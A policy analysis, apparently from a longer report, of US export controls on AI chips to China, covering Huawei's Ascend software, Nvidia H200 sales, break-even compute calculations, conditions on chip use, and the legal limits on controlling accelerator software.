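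The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a middle position in its March 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It judged that controls could at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. To succeed, the United States had to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. By late 2026 it had clearly failed to prevent the smuggling. It had also failed to prevent a viable alternative for large-scale serving by expert labs, though Huawei still cannot supply nearly as many chips as Chinese companies want. CSIS's judgement has held up well, partly because "slow and disrupt" is an easier standard to meet than the one many supporters and critics apply.

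Companies on both sides of this debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic, an American lab that competes with Chinese labs, advocates tighter controls on their compute, while Nvidia earns money when the government relaxes controls. Their arguments could still be right, but these interests are a reason to rely on production figures and disclosed training runs over companies' forecasts.

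### Whether the controls caused the software effort

China began its drive for self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, according to the Asia Society commentary, and Huawei first released CANN in 2018, both before the US chip controls of October 2022. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, therefore oversimplifies when it says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that an attempt to build a wall "laid the foundation for a burgeoning industry".

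After a software stack is written, it still needs demanding customers to expose its faults. The first year of the controls gives some idea of how Chinese labs behave when they can buy good Nvidia chips. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS reports that these sales were legal until October 2023 and that the chips were good enough to leave almost no demand for smuggled ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

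Without the controls, most leading labs would probably have stayed with Nvidia, and CANN would have improved mainly through Huawei's own models and the work of state-owned companies. Beijing's preference for domestic products would still have brought Huawei some customers. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, a much broader aim than replacing Nvidia. The controls therefore probably sped up the software but did not start the effort, and any estimate of how many years they saved Huawei would be a guess.

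A rough calculation shows how much the controls would have to benefit China to make up for the chips they deny it. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. If China had bought 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have received about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Huawei's output. At 40% utilisation, those chips would deliver the computing power of 1.8 million H100s running at full rated speed. If the controls raised utilisation of Huawei's Ascend chips from 20% to 30%, the gain across Huawei's 2026 output would equal 88,000 H100s on the same measure, about a twentieth of the computing power lost.

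The assumed 20% share for China may be too high, because Nvidia's supply is limited and Beijing might have restricted the purchases. But even with a 5% share, the loss would be about five times the gain. So far, the controls have deprived China of far more compute than better software has added.

That balance could shift as Huawei makes more chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei supplies 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. The same ten points of utilisation would then equal 1.2 to 1.8 million H100s at full speed, about as much as the 2026 loss, though Nvidia's sales to China would presumably have grown by then too. People who think the controls will backfire are therefore relying more on Chinese hardware in the 2030s than on the software.

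Without controls on manufacturing, Huawei could have ordered its dies from TSMC and bought HBM from South Korea openly. Even with weaker software than it has now, it might have become a more dangerous competitor to Nvidia than it is today, particularly outside China. The chip controls gave Huawei its customers, but the equipment, memory and foundry controls have kept it from supplying them fully.

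### Signs that denial is failing

Better utilisation on Ascend is a poor sign, because it can rise to Nvidia's level while China remains badly short of chips. These measures bear more directly on denial:

| Measure | Late 2026 | Denial would be failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of rated compute | About 3.8% of Nvidia's | The share kept rising after the foreign memory ran out |
| China's installed compute | Official total up 2.5 times in a year | It grew clearly faster than the world's for several years |
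| Largest documented run on Chinese chips | About 10²⁵ operations | Several labs completed runs of 10²⁶ within three months |
| Limits on users | DeepSeek restricts free users | Labs lifted such limits while demand kept growing |
| Gap between Chinese and American models | Months | It shrank and stayed small |

China's installed "intelligent" computing power grew 146% in a year, or about 2.5-fold, to 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, according to figures in Chi and Xu's article. Epoch AI estimated similar growth for the world, at 2.6-fold. The two figures cover different chips and periods, but nothing in them suggests that China is catching up. The official total also probably leaves out chips rented abroad, so it could rise faster just because companies moved work back to China after the remote-access rule.

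How the United States should respond to a jump in China's compute depends on the cause. If smugglers had found a new route, better enforcement could help. If Chinese HBM had arrived in quantity, the control on memory would no longer be effective, and tighter checks on chip shipments would not change that. HBM production at the memory maker CXMT is therefore the earliest warning sign. SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, and much higher production would require new projections of Huawei's output.

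Officials mention the gap between US and Chinese models more than any other measure, but it is the hardest to interpret. AI Futures Project put it at three to six months, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that it could grow to nine. Ahmed links the possible slowdown to the export controls and to a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The gap could narrow because of distillation or better algorithms even if the chip shortage remained as severe as before. The controls would then still be withholding compute, and the United States would have to ask why its extra compute was no longer producing better models.

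## Whether selling Nvidia chips keeps China dependent on CUDA

Refusing to sell chips to China weakens the leverage the United States gets from Chinese dependence on CUDA, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have less reason to keep using its software. Supporters of sales think the United States loses more from this than it gains by denying China the chips.

### The argument for selling

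Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on CUDA. He said that half of all AI developers are in China and that the country contributes more open models than any other. He argued that while these developers build on Nvidia's chips, their models run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If they lose access to Nvidia, he said, they will tune their models for Chinese chips, giving countries that adopt the models a reason to buy those chips too. Huang compared CUDA to x86 and Arm, the processor designs used in most personal computers and phones, which customers rarely abandon because switching takes so much time and effort.

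US officials make a similar argument. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a critical commentary, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan equating victory in the AI race with market share. David Sacks, another adviser to President Trump, warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek's models.

Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, a newsletter article by an opponent of the sales, clearly sets out the case for them before rejecting it. According to that case, money that Alibaba or Tencent spends at Nvidia cannot pay for Huawei's research, and systems built on CUDA are expensive to move to other platforms. Once China's AI industry runs on CUDA, the argument goes, Washington can threaten to cut off supply, and Beijing may cooperate to avoid that.

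For sales to work this way, four things have to be true:

- Companies that buy Nvidia chips keep writing for CUDA alone.
- Their purchases take users and revenue away from Huawei.
- Beijing would give something up to avoid losing the supply.
- The delay to Chinese software costs China more compute than the chips provide.

### What happened when sales were legal

US policy has changed several times, which gives some evidence of what Chinese companies do when they can buy Nvidia chips. In the first year of the controls, Nvidia could legally sell the H800, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. This supports the argument for sales, since a leading lab with access to good Nvidia chips chose CUDA.

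The evidence since then is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's slow H20 chip to China. It reversed this in August in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much faster H200, with a 25% charge.

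| Period | Chip sales | Work on Chinese software |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | The US restricts the H20 | DeepSeek tries to train R2 on Ascend and fails |
| August 2025 | The US allows the H20 again | Huawei announces that it will open CANN's source code |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | The US approves the H200, but very few arrive | DeepSeek's V4 supports Ascend at release |
| August to October 2026 | Some companies receive about 10,000 H200s each | CANN moves to community development, and DeepSeek publishes tools for Ascend |
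| November and December 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips | DeepSeek publishes its production code for Ascend |

Chinese work on software for domestic AI chips shows no sign of having slowed when Washington allowed Nvidia sales. This is only weak evidence against the lock-in argument, because Chinese companies have not had a large and dependable supply of good Nvidia chips since April 2025. Also, the first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent, while most of the published Ascend work comes from other companies, such as DeepSeek and China Telecom. Better evidence would be whether engineers at ByteDance and Tencent wrote less code for Ascend after the H200s arrived.

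### Beijing's limits on purchases

Few H200s arrived because Beijing restricted them. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Washington had licensed roughly ten companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each. Beijing directed most of these chips to Hong Kong instead of the mainland.

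Chinese officials also told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. This policy gives labs Nvidia chips for training, where Ascend's software is weakest, while Huawei keeps the inference users whose work improves CANN. If Ascend becomes good enough for training, Beijing can stop approving H200s.

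By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's unnamed sources. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would need about 840 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for the chips Beijing wants to keep there.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that no more were going out and gave no reason, Reuters reported. The $2.4 billion cannot have paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 each. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, it would pay for 60,000 to 80,000.

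Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned the week before. Nvidia's board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and on 17 November it ruled out his return. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him six days later, after hearing from senior US officials, but is still investigating. Chu reports that US lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours on 1 December. Huang had lobbied for months before the H200 approval, so his return gives the sales back their best-known advocate. It is unclear whether shipments will resume.

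IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Few of these can have been licensed H200s, because a US trade official told Congress in mid-July that only a very small quantity of licensed chips had shipped. The 40% estimate for the domestic share of China's compute at the end of the year assumes that all 678,000 were licensed H200s, so the actual share is probably higher.

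### Whether buyers stay on CUDA

CNAS compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer doesn't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later add a generator from another company. Similarly, a Chinese lab can run Nvidia chips while preparing its software for Ascend. CNAS points out that American labs have already reduced their reliance on CUDA. Anthropic moved most of its work from Nvidia's chips to other companies', and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

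These examples show that leaving CUDA is possible, but both labs moved to chips from rich companies that could use the best foundries. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chair, admitted in September 2025 that the company's tools lagged behind Nvidia's and that many engineers were reluctant to switch, according to TMTPOST's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (2025).

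Some Chinese labs now write software for both Nvidia and Chinese chips. DeepSeek's serving software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and on the Ascend 950. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said that more than ten Chinese chip makers supported its SenseNova Loop-9B model on its release day, according to Chu. A lab that maintains its code for two kinds of chip has already done most of the work needed to switch, so buying more Nvidia chips does little to make it dependent on CUDA again.

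Chinese orders for one of Nvidia's slower products are better evidence of a compute shortage than of attachment to CUDA. Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that meet the US export limits, at about $11,400 each, mostly for inference, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). A year earlier, they were reluctant to buy a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because it cost too much for its performance. CUDA was just as useful to them then, but compute has since become scarcer.

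The orders may also exaggerate demand. Nvidia can make at most 3 million of the cards next year for the whole world and may fill only 5% to 10% of the Chinese orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order ten times what it needs. The low supply also weakens the lock-in argument, because Nvidia would have to give Chinese customers production capacity that its other customers want.

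### Whether sales take users from Huawei

Nvidia's sales to China barely reduce Huawei's revenue in 2026, because Chinese companies want far more Ascend chips than Huawei can finish with the memory it has. If ByteDance buys H200s instead of Ascend chips, another company will buy the Ascend chips, and Huawei will earn about the same. Nvidia's sales would take much more revenue from Huawei if it had chips it could not sell.

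Sales of Nvidia chips could still slow CANN's development by changing who uses Ascend. CANN improves when skilled labs use it for demanding work, and a lab with plenty of H200s may leave Ascend to less demanding users. Huawei would then sell the same number of chips but learn less from its customers. This is the most plausible way for sales to delay CANN, but Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference limits the effect.

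CNAS argues that Beijing will build a domestic stack whatever the United States sells, because it has a well-funded national strategy to do so. Culpium adds that no foreign company has established an unassailable position in China during its author's 25 years of reporting on the industry. A foreign supplier can still dominate a market for decades before losing it, as Intel did in Chinese personal computers. But the lock-in argument depends on CUDA holding its position even though the Chinese government is already telling companies what to buy.

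Patel also objected that Huang was claiming both that Chinese companies need Nvidia's better chips and that they would manage with Huawei's if they couldn't get them. Huang replied that people use what they have when nothing better is available. The two claims can both be true, but together they limit the argument for sales. Refusing to sell does serious damage to Chinese labs now if leaving CUDA is very hard, but there is little dependence to preserve if leaving is easy. Sales make the most sense when labs could leave but would rather stay, and when the supply of Nvidia chips is reliable enough for them to do so.

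### Whether a threat to cut supply would work

After a cut-off, the chips that customers already have keep working. Customers lose new chips, repairs and future software, which hurts a growing company. But the company can keep using its existing chips while it switches to an alternative.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence of how it would respond to a threat to withhold chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026, yet Beijing kept most of them off the mainland during a severe shortage. Washington gains little by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing is already refusing. Beijing may be holding out for better chips or terms, in which case a different offer could give Washington more leverage.

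Chinese companies are more exposed than their government. By October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is around $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Such prices give companies a reason to lobby Beijing, and they may have helped persuade it to let some chips in over the summer. So China's dependence on Nvidia does give the US leverage, but only through companies that cannot overrule their own government.

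Threatening to cut off supply also weakens the threat, because customers can prepare for it. Xu said that Huawei refused to make its chips compatible with CUDA because CUDA might one day become unavailable. Huawei had already lost the right to use Intel's technology for linking processors. Huawei has been under its own US sanctions since 2019, so its decision is weak evidence of what Alibaba would do. But Alibaba has since seen the United States ban the H20 and allow it again four months later, and Nvidia stop shipping the H200 without explanation. A customer who expects another interruption has reason to prepare its code for Ascend even while it buys from Nvidia. The United States would have to promise a steady supply to make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and then break that promise to use their dependence as leverage.

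### A break-even calculation

Sales give China compute now, in exchange for software that may mature later. The following formula shows how long the delay has to be before China has lost as much compute as it gained:

break-even delay = (chips sold × their utilisation × years of use) ÷ (stock of Chinese chips × utilisation lost)

Suppose China buys 600,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, and runs them at 40% utilisation for five years. It gains 600,000 × 40% × 5, or 1.2 million H100-years, where an H100-year is a year of work by an H100 at full speed. Suppose also that the sales keep Chinese chips at 30% utilisation when they would otherwise have reached 40%. With 1.8 million H100-equivalents of Chinese chips, roughly the stock at the end of 2026, China loses 1.8 million × 10%, or 180,000 H100-years, for each year of delay. The delay would therefore have to last almost seven years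 for China to lose as much computing work as it gained.

| H200s sold | Break-even delay with 1.8 million H100-equivalents of Chinese chips | With 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 600,000 (the Hong Kong stockpile) | 6.7 years | 10 months |
| 3 million (McGuire's case) | 33 years | 4 years |

On the current stock, selling Nvidia chips is a bad trade for the United States by this measure. Ascend utilisation on a difficult new model rose from 12% to 34% in a single project, so the sales seem unlikely to hold it back for seven years.

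The last column uses the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei's output in 2030. At that output, a ten-month delay would be enough to offset the sale of 600,000 H200s. But the delay would have to occur around 2030. By then, the chips sold in 2026 would be near the end of their useful life, and several years of AI-written kernels might have closed the software gap anyway. Sales would also have to continue until then to keep customers on CUDA, which would give China more compute.

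Different assumptions could move the result in either direction. China's net gain would be smaller if H200 purchases led Huawei to make fewer chips, though that is unlikely while memory limits production. If compute is worth more in 2027 than in 2030, because AI systems are helping to build their successors, the break-even delay is longer.

The formula also leaves out the money that sales to China provide for Nvidia's research. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, so the $2.4 billion of sales was about 2% of the total. Nvidia can clearly afford its research without China for now. Fully opening the Chinese market would bring in much more revenue, but it would also give China far more compute.

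### Chinese systems in other countries

Huang's concern about other countries applies whether or not Chinese labs stay on CUDA out of habit. If popular Chinese models ran best on Huawei's Ascend chips, foreign customers might buy those chips to run them. Huang told Patel that a DeepSeek release that came out first on Huawei's chips would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

DeepSeek designed V4, which appeared the same month, partly for Ascend. Patel had argued that an open model can run on any accelerator and that Nvidia's engineers would find ways to optimise it. They did optimise V4, and its output on Nvidia's GB300 rose about fivefold by June. A model's design can favour one chip, but Nvidia has the engineers and the incentive to reduce that advantage.

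The White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, has compared AI exports to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei won many customers because the United States had no comparable package to offer. AI Frontiers replies that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas an AI chip can run models from anyone. The reply is right about models but less convincing about the software needed to run them, since a country that builds its data centres around Ascend also needs CANN and engineers who know it.

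Huawei has so far had too few chips to test this. In December 2025 AI Frontiers reported that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and probably would not until it could meet domestic demand. Since then Malaysia has considered Ascend chips for its national AI cloud, and Huawei has opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to foreign customers, but neither step shows that a foreign customer has chosen Ascend for large-scale work.

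Huawei could still supply chips for a few prominent foreign deals. If Malaysia spent the whole $494 million for its cloud project on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, or less than 2% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Ten such orders would take a sixth of that output away from Chinese labs, which are already short of chips. Huawei would need much more memory to export enough chips to threaten Nvidia's position, so the controls on memory and equipment protect Nvidia's foreign market more directly than sales to China do.

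Mature software would make each of these deals easier to win, because not every foreign buyer can expect Huawei to send engineers as it did for Baidu and Tencent.

### Conditions attached to American chips

Some people value China's dependence more for the chance to set conditions on chip sales than for its commercial benefits. The United States already attaches conditions to H200 sales, including approval of buyers and laboratory tests before export. It could add terms about where the chips go, what customers report, or which safety tests customers' models must pass.

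In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so an answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing, but it cannot identify the user. The Chinese government distrusts such functions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

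Renting gives the United States more control than selling. AI Frontiers recommends that American cloud companies rent out chips, check who their customers are and watch for prohibited uses, such as very large training runs. The difference between the cases looks like this:

| Condition | Nvidia chip owned in China | Nvidia chip rented from an American cloud | Ascend chip in China |
|---|---|---|---|
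| Location | A check works if the chip supports it and stays connected | The cloud company knows | No American check |
| Reporting of large training runs | Depends on the buyer's honesty | The cloud company can see the number of chips and the duration | Depends on Chinese rules |
| Safety tests before release | Washington can refuse further sales | The cloud company can refuse service | Depends on Chinese rules |

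None of these conditions applies to a lab that trains on Ascend chips with CANN in a Chinese data centre, because no American company supplies the lab with anything that the US government could withhold.

A lab that uses both kinds of chip can also rent American chips to serve ordinary customers, accepting every condition on their use, and train its most sensitive model on Ascend, where those conditions don't apply. Poor software used to make this expensive, but each improvement in CANN reduces the number of Ascend chips the lab needs for that training.

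Even if Ascend's software were as good as CUDA, Chinese labs would still have some reason to accept conditions on chip sales, because they would still be short of chips. A lab might agree to report its training runs in return for another 50,000 GPUs. But this leverage would depend on the shortage, which the United States maintains by denying chips, and unrestricted sales would end the shortage. Strict conditions would also make the offer less attractive, and a lab will accept them only as long as it prefers them to going without the extra compute.

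To regulate models trained on Chinese chips, the United States would need an agreement with China. Huang told Patel that the way to prevent dangerous uses of AI is dialogue with Chinese researchers and with governments. The two governments could agree that a lab must report any training run above a set number of operations and test the model before release. China would have to apply the rule to its own labs, and the United States would presumably have to do the same.

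Each side would also want to verify compliance. Inspectors could count chips and compare a data centre's electricity use with the runs its owner reports, but they would also need to know how good the software is. An agreement that converted chip counts into operations at current utilisation would soon underestimate what Ascend clusters can do, so the conversion should use a figure close to the best utilisation engineers could reach.

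The United States would have to offer something in return. Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests that offering more chips of that generation would gain little. Chinese chip makers need memory and manufacturing equipment more, but relaxing the controls on those would let Huawei make more of its own chips, on which the United States cannot impose conditions.

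## Whether accelerator software could be controlled as chips are

If better software makes every Chinese chip more useful, the United States could try to restrict the software as well as the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the usual explanation of why governments can control chips. Large collections of AI chips are easy to detect, their owners can exclude others from using them, their computing power is easy to quantify, and only a few companies can make them. Software mostly lacks these properties.

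### How software compares with chips

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a building that is visible in satellite images. The kernels that run on it fit on a memory stick and can't be detected that way.

A chip is in one place at a time and has limited capacity, so whoever holds it can cut off other users by disconnecting it. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. A company can still keep unpublished code secret, as Nvidia does with much of CUDA's source code, but it cannot take back the compiled versions already on Chinese servers.

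Regulators would struggle to set a threshold for software. A chip has a fixed total processing performance, which BIS can write into a rule, but the quality of a software stack depends on the model and on the team using it. The Shenzhen engineers who trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 12% utilisation and reached 34% on the same chips, so a 30% threshold would have left their code unrestricted at the start of the project and restricted it at the end. BIS could instead restrict software by function, for example by covering all "compilers for advanced accelerators", but that rule would apply equally to a student's experiment and a production compiler.

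Few companies can make advanced chips. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for processes of 10 nanometres and below, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced processes use. Accelerator software also comes from single companies, since Nvidia alone makes CUDA and Huawei alone makes CANN. Washington can give Nvidia orders about CUDA, but it can't control CANN in the same way because only Beijing can give orders to Huawei.

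Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other things that go into AI. Accelerator software is closest to their "algorithms":

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Medium |

Talent scores higher than algorithms on the first two properties, which suggests that a government could restrict the people who write kernels more easily than the kernels themselves. The paper adds that civil liberties rightly limit such restrictions.

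### Where the software comes from

What the United States could do depends on who wrote the code:

| Software | Who could withhold it | What Ascend users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own code, such as CUDA and its libraries | Nvidia, on US orders | Almost nothing, because it doesn't run on Ascend |
| Open-source projects with many American contributors, such as PyTorch, vLLM, Triton and LLVM | Nobody, for versions already public | Future American contributions, reviews and tests |
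| Huawei's code, such as CANN and torch_npu | Huawei or Beijing | Nothing through US action |

Open-source projects matter more to Ascend than the software Washington has the most power over. They include Triton, a language OpenAI developed for writing kernels, and LLVM, a set of compiler components that Huawei uses in its own compiler. But their licences let anyone copy, change and redistribute them, so if American contributors left, Chinese engineers could continue from the last public version.

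A separate Chinese version of PyTorch would gradually lose compatibility with code written elsewhere, because PyTorch changes constantly. But Huawei already maintains its adapter, torch_npu, outside PyTorch's main code, so the company is used to repairing the adapter when others change PyTorch. According to Bruegel, Huawei has also been recruiting Chinese labs and universities to an open community for Ascend developers. These people could take over some of the work.

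### What US law covers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the chip controls, apply to software and technical information as well as goods. An exporter must determine whether an item is subject to the EAR and, if so, whether sending it requires a licence.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover items in the United States and items of US origin anywhere in the world. They generally cover foreign software sent to China if controlled American software makes up more than 25% of its value. They also cover some foreign products made with particular American technology or software, which is how they apply to chips made in Taiwan.

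Not everything subject to the EAR needs a licence, and most ordinary business software can be exported to China without one. An item needs a licence if the control list restricts it for its destination, or if the rules restrict the buyer or the intended use. Huawei has been on BIS's Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it nearly anything subject to the EAR.

The Commerce Control List's software entries for advanced chips mainly cover programs for designing and producing them. Nvidia's CUDA helps customers use the chips, so to restrict it BIS would probably have to write a new entry or send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement BIS added in November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries also covers "related software and technology", but it applies to American products, not Huawei's.

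The largest gap is the exclusion for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software falls outside the EAR when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion doesn't depend on who downloads the software, so Huawei can lawfully use PyTorch despite being on the Entity List. CUDA is also free to download, but Nvidia's licence limits redistribution, so it arguably doesn't count as published.

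These examples show how the rules would probably apply:

| Action | Likely position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| An American posts a kernel for Ascend on a public website | Published, so the kernel is not subject to the EAR |
| Nvidia shows secret source code to a Chinese citizen without permanent residence, in California | A "deemed export" to China, which may need a licence |
| Nvidia gives the same person only the compiled program | Not a deemed export |
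| An American company privately sells Huawei a faster library | An export to a listed company, which needs a licence |
| A Huawei engineer in Shenzhen writes a kernel | Usually outside the EAR |

Huawei's code could in theory come under the EAR if it contained enough controlled American software or if Huawei used certain American tools to make it. Even then, Huawei would supply its Chinese customers without going through an American company that BIS could order to stop. Huawei has also decided to open CANN's source, and the published parts fall within the EAR's exclusion for published software.

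BIS can narrow the exclusion for published software, and has done so twice. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. BIS could conceivably make a similar exception for kernels that are ready to run on Ascend, but it would have to defend that exception in court, where the encryption cases would be the main obstacle.

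### What happened with encryption

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the licensing system unlawfully restrained publication.

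*Bernstein* did not settle the question, though people often cite it as if it had. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before they did. Later that year, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left room for the government to restrict it on national security grounds. A ban on publishing Ascend kernels would therefore face a serious challenge with an uncertain outcome.

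The old rules also made an odd distinction between print and disk. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) shows that Commerce excluded the software from its ordinary guidance on publication. A printed book of encryption source code could be exported without permission, but the same code on a disk could not. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exploited this by printing its source code as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned back into computers. BIS keeps the distinction in its current text, though publishing encryption code online now usually requires no more than an email notice.

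Because of US export controls, American companies for years sold foreign customers weaker encryption than they sold at home. A control on accelerator software would probably also restrict what Nvidia sells much more effectively than what programmers publish.

### Chip-design software as a bargaining chip

In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, that they needed licences to sell it to China. China depends heavily on this commercial software, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip before manufacture. BIS lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade deal under which China would approve exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

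This episode is the best evidence that the United States can control proprietary software quickly. A few suppliers dominate the market, and they can withhold updates, technical support and new licence keys. The restriction ended because China could also withhold something valuable. It lasted less than six weeks, which was too short to show how much it would have slowed Chinese chip designers.

A similar exchange followed in October 2025, when President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software" after China expanded its rare-earth controls, according to Trivium China's *Trump threatens controls on “all critical software”* (2025). Tom's Hardware thought a complete ban on such software could have done more damage than the tariff. Lowenkron's *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (2025) reported that after Trump and Xi met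 in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the new curbs and end its investigations of American chip companies. The software threat did not become a rule.

In both cases Washington used software as leverage to obtain rare earths. It may do so again, but a control it is willing to trade away can't reliably slow Chinese AI for years.

### Model weights, RISC-V and Linux

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are as easy to copy as software, so the rule tied them to hardware. According to BIS, it covered weights that a company produced abroad in a data centre with controlled American chips, including later fine-tuned versions. Models with published weights were exempt. BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Tying CANN to American hardware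 in the same way would achieve little, because Huawei can develop it on Ascend chips.

RISC-V shows that an open project can react to possible export controls before any exist. It is an open instruction set, which defines the basic commands a processor can carry out, and Chinese companies use it to avoid depending on American or British designs. The foundation behind it moved from the United States to Switzerland. In 2023, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V, but BIS imposed no such control.

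Senator Mark Warner returned to the subject in a September 2025 letter to BIS, objecting that Chinese companies held nearly half the seats on the RISC-V board and that some of them, including Huawei, were on the Entity List (Warner 2025). He raised the same concern about AI software, naming the PyTorch Foundation. According to McMahon, Huawei joined that foundation in October 2023 with the unanimous approval of its leading members, including Nvidia, and gained a seat on the governing board.

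Senator Mark Warner suggested that BIS use its power over deemed exports when American companies contribute to projects that listed Chinese companies help govern. According to his office's *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), the target is organisations that corporations run for their members, and most open source would stay outside the rules. But the power applies only to material subject to the EAR. It could cover a private meeting where Nvidia's engineers show Huawei's engineers secret designs. A patch that anyone can read on PyTorch's website is published, and section 734.7 excludes published material from the EAR, so BIS would first have to change that section.

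The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux in October 2024 went further than anything BIS has done to an open-source project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, cited compliance requirements when he removed about a dozen people from the list of those responsible for parts of the code. Another developer explained that the policy applied to employees of companies under US sanctions. The Russians lost their official roles, but they and their employers could still download Linux and change their own copies.

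The Linux case also rested on a different law. Treasury sanctions can bar Americans from nearly all dealings with a company, while the Entity List restricts only what people may send it. Removing Huawei from PyTorch the same way would require the Treasury to impose full blocking sanctions on Huawei, a much larger step than a software control.

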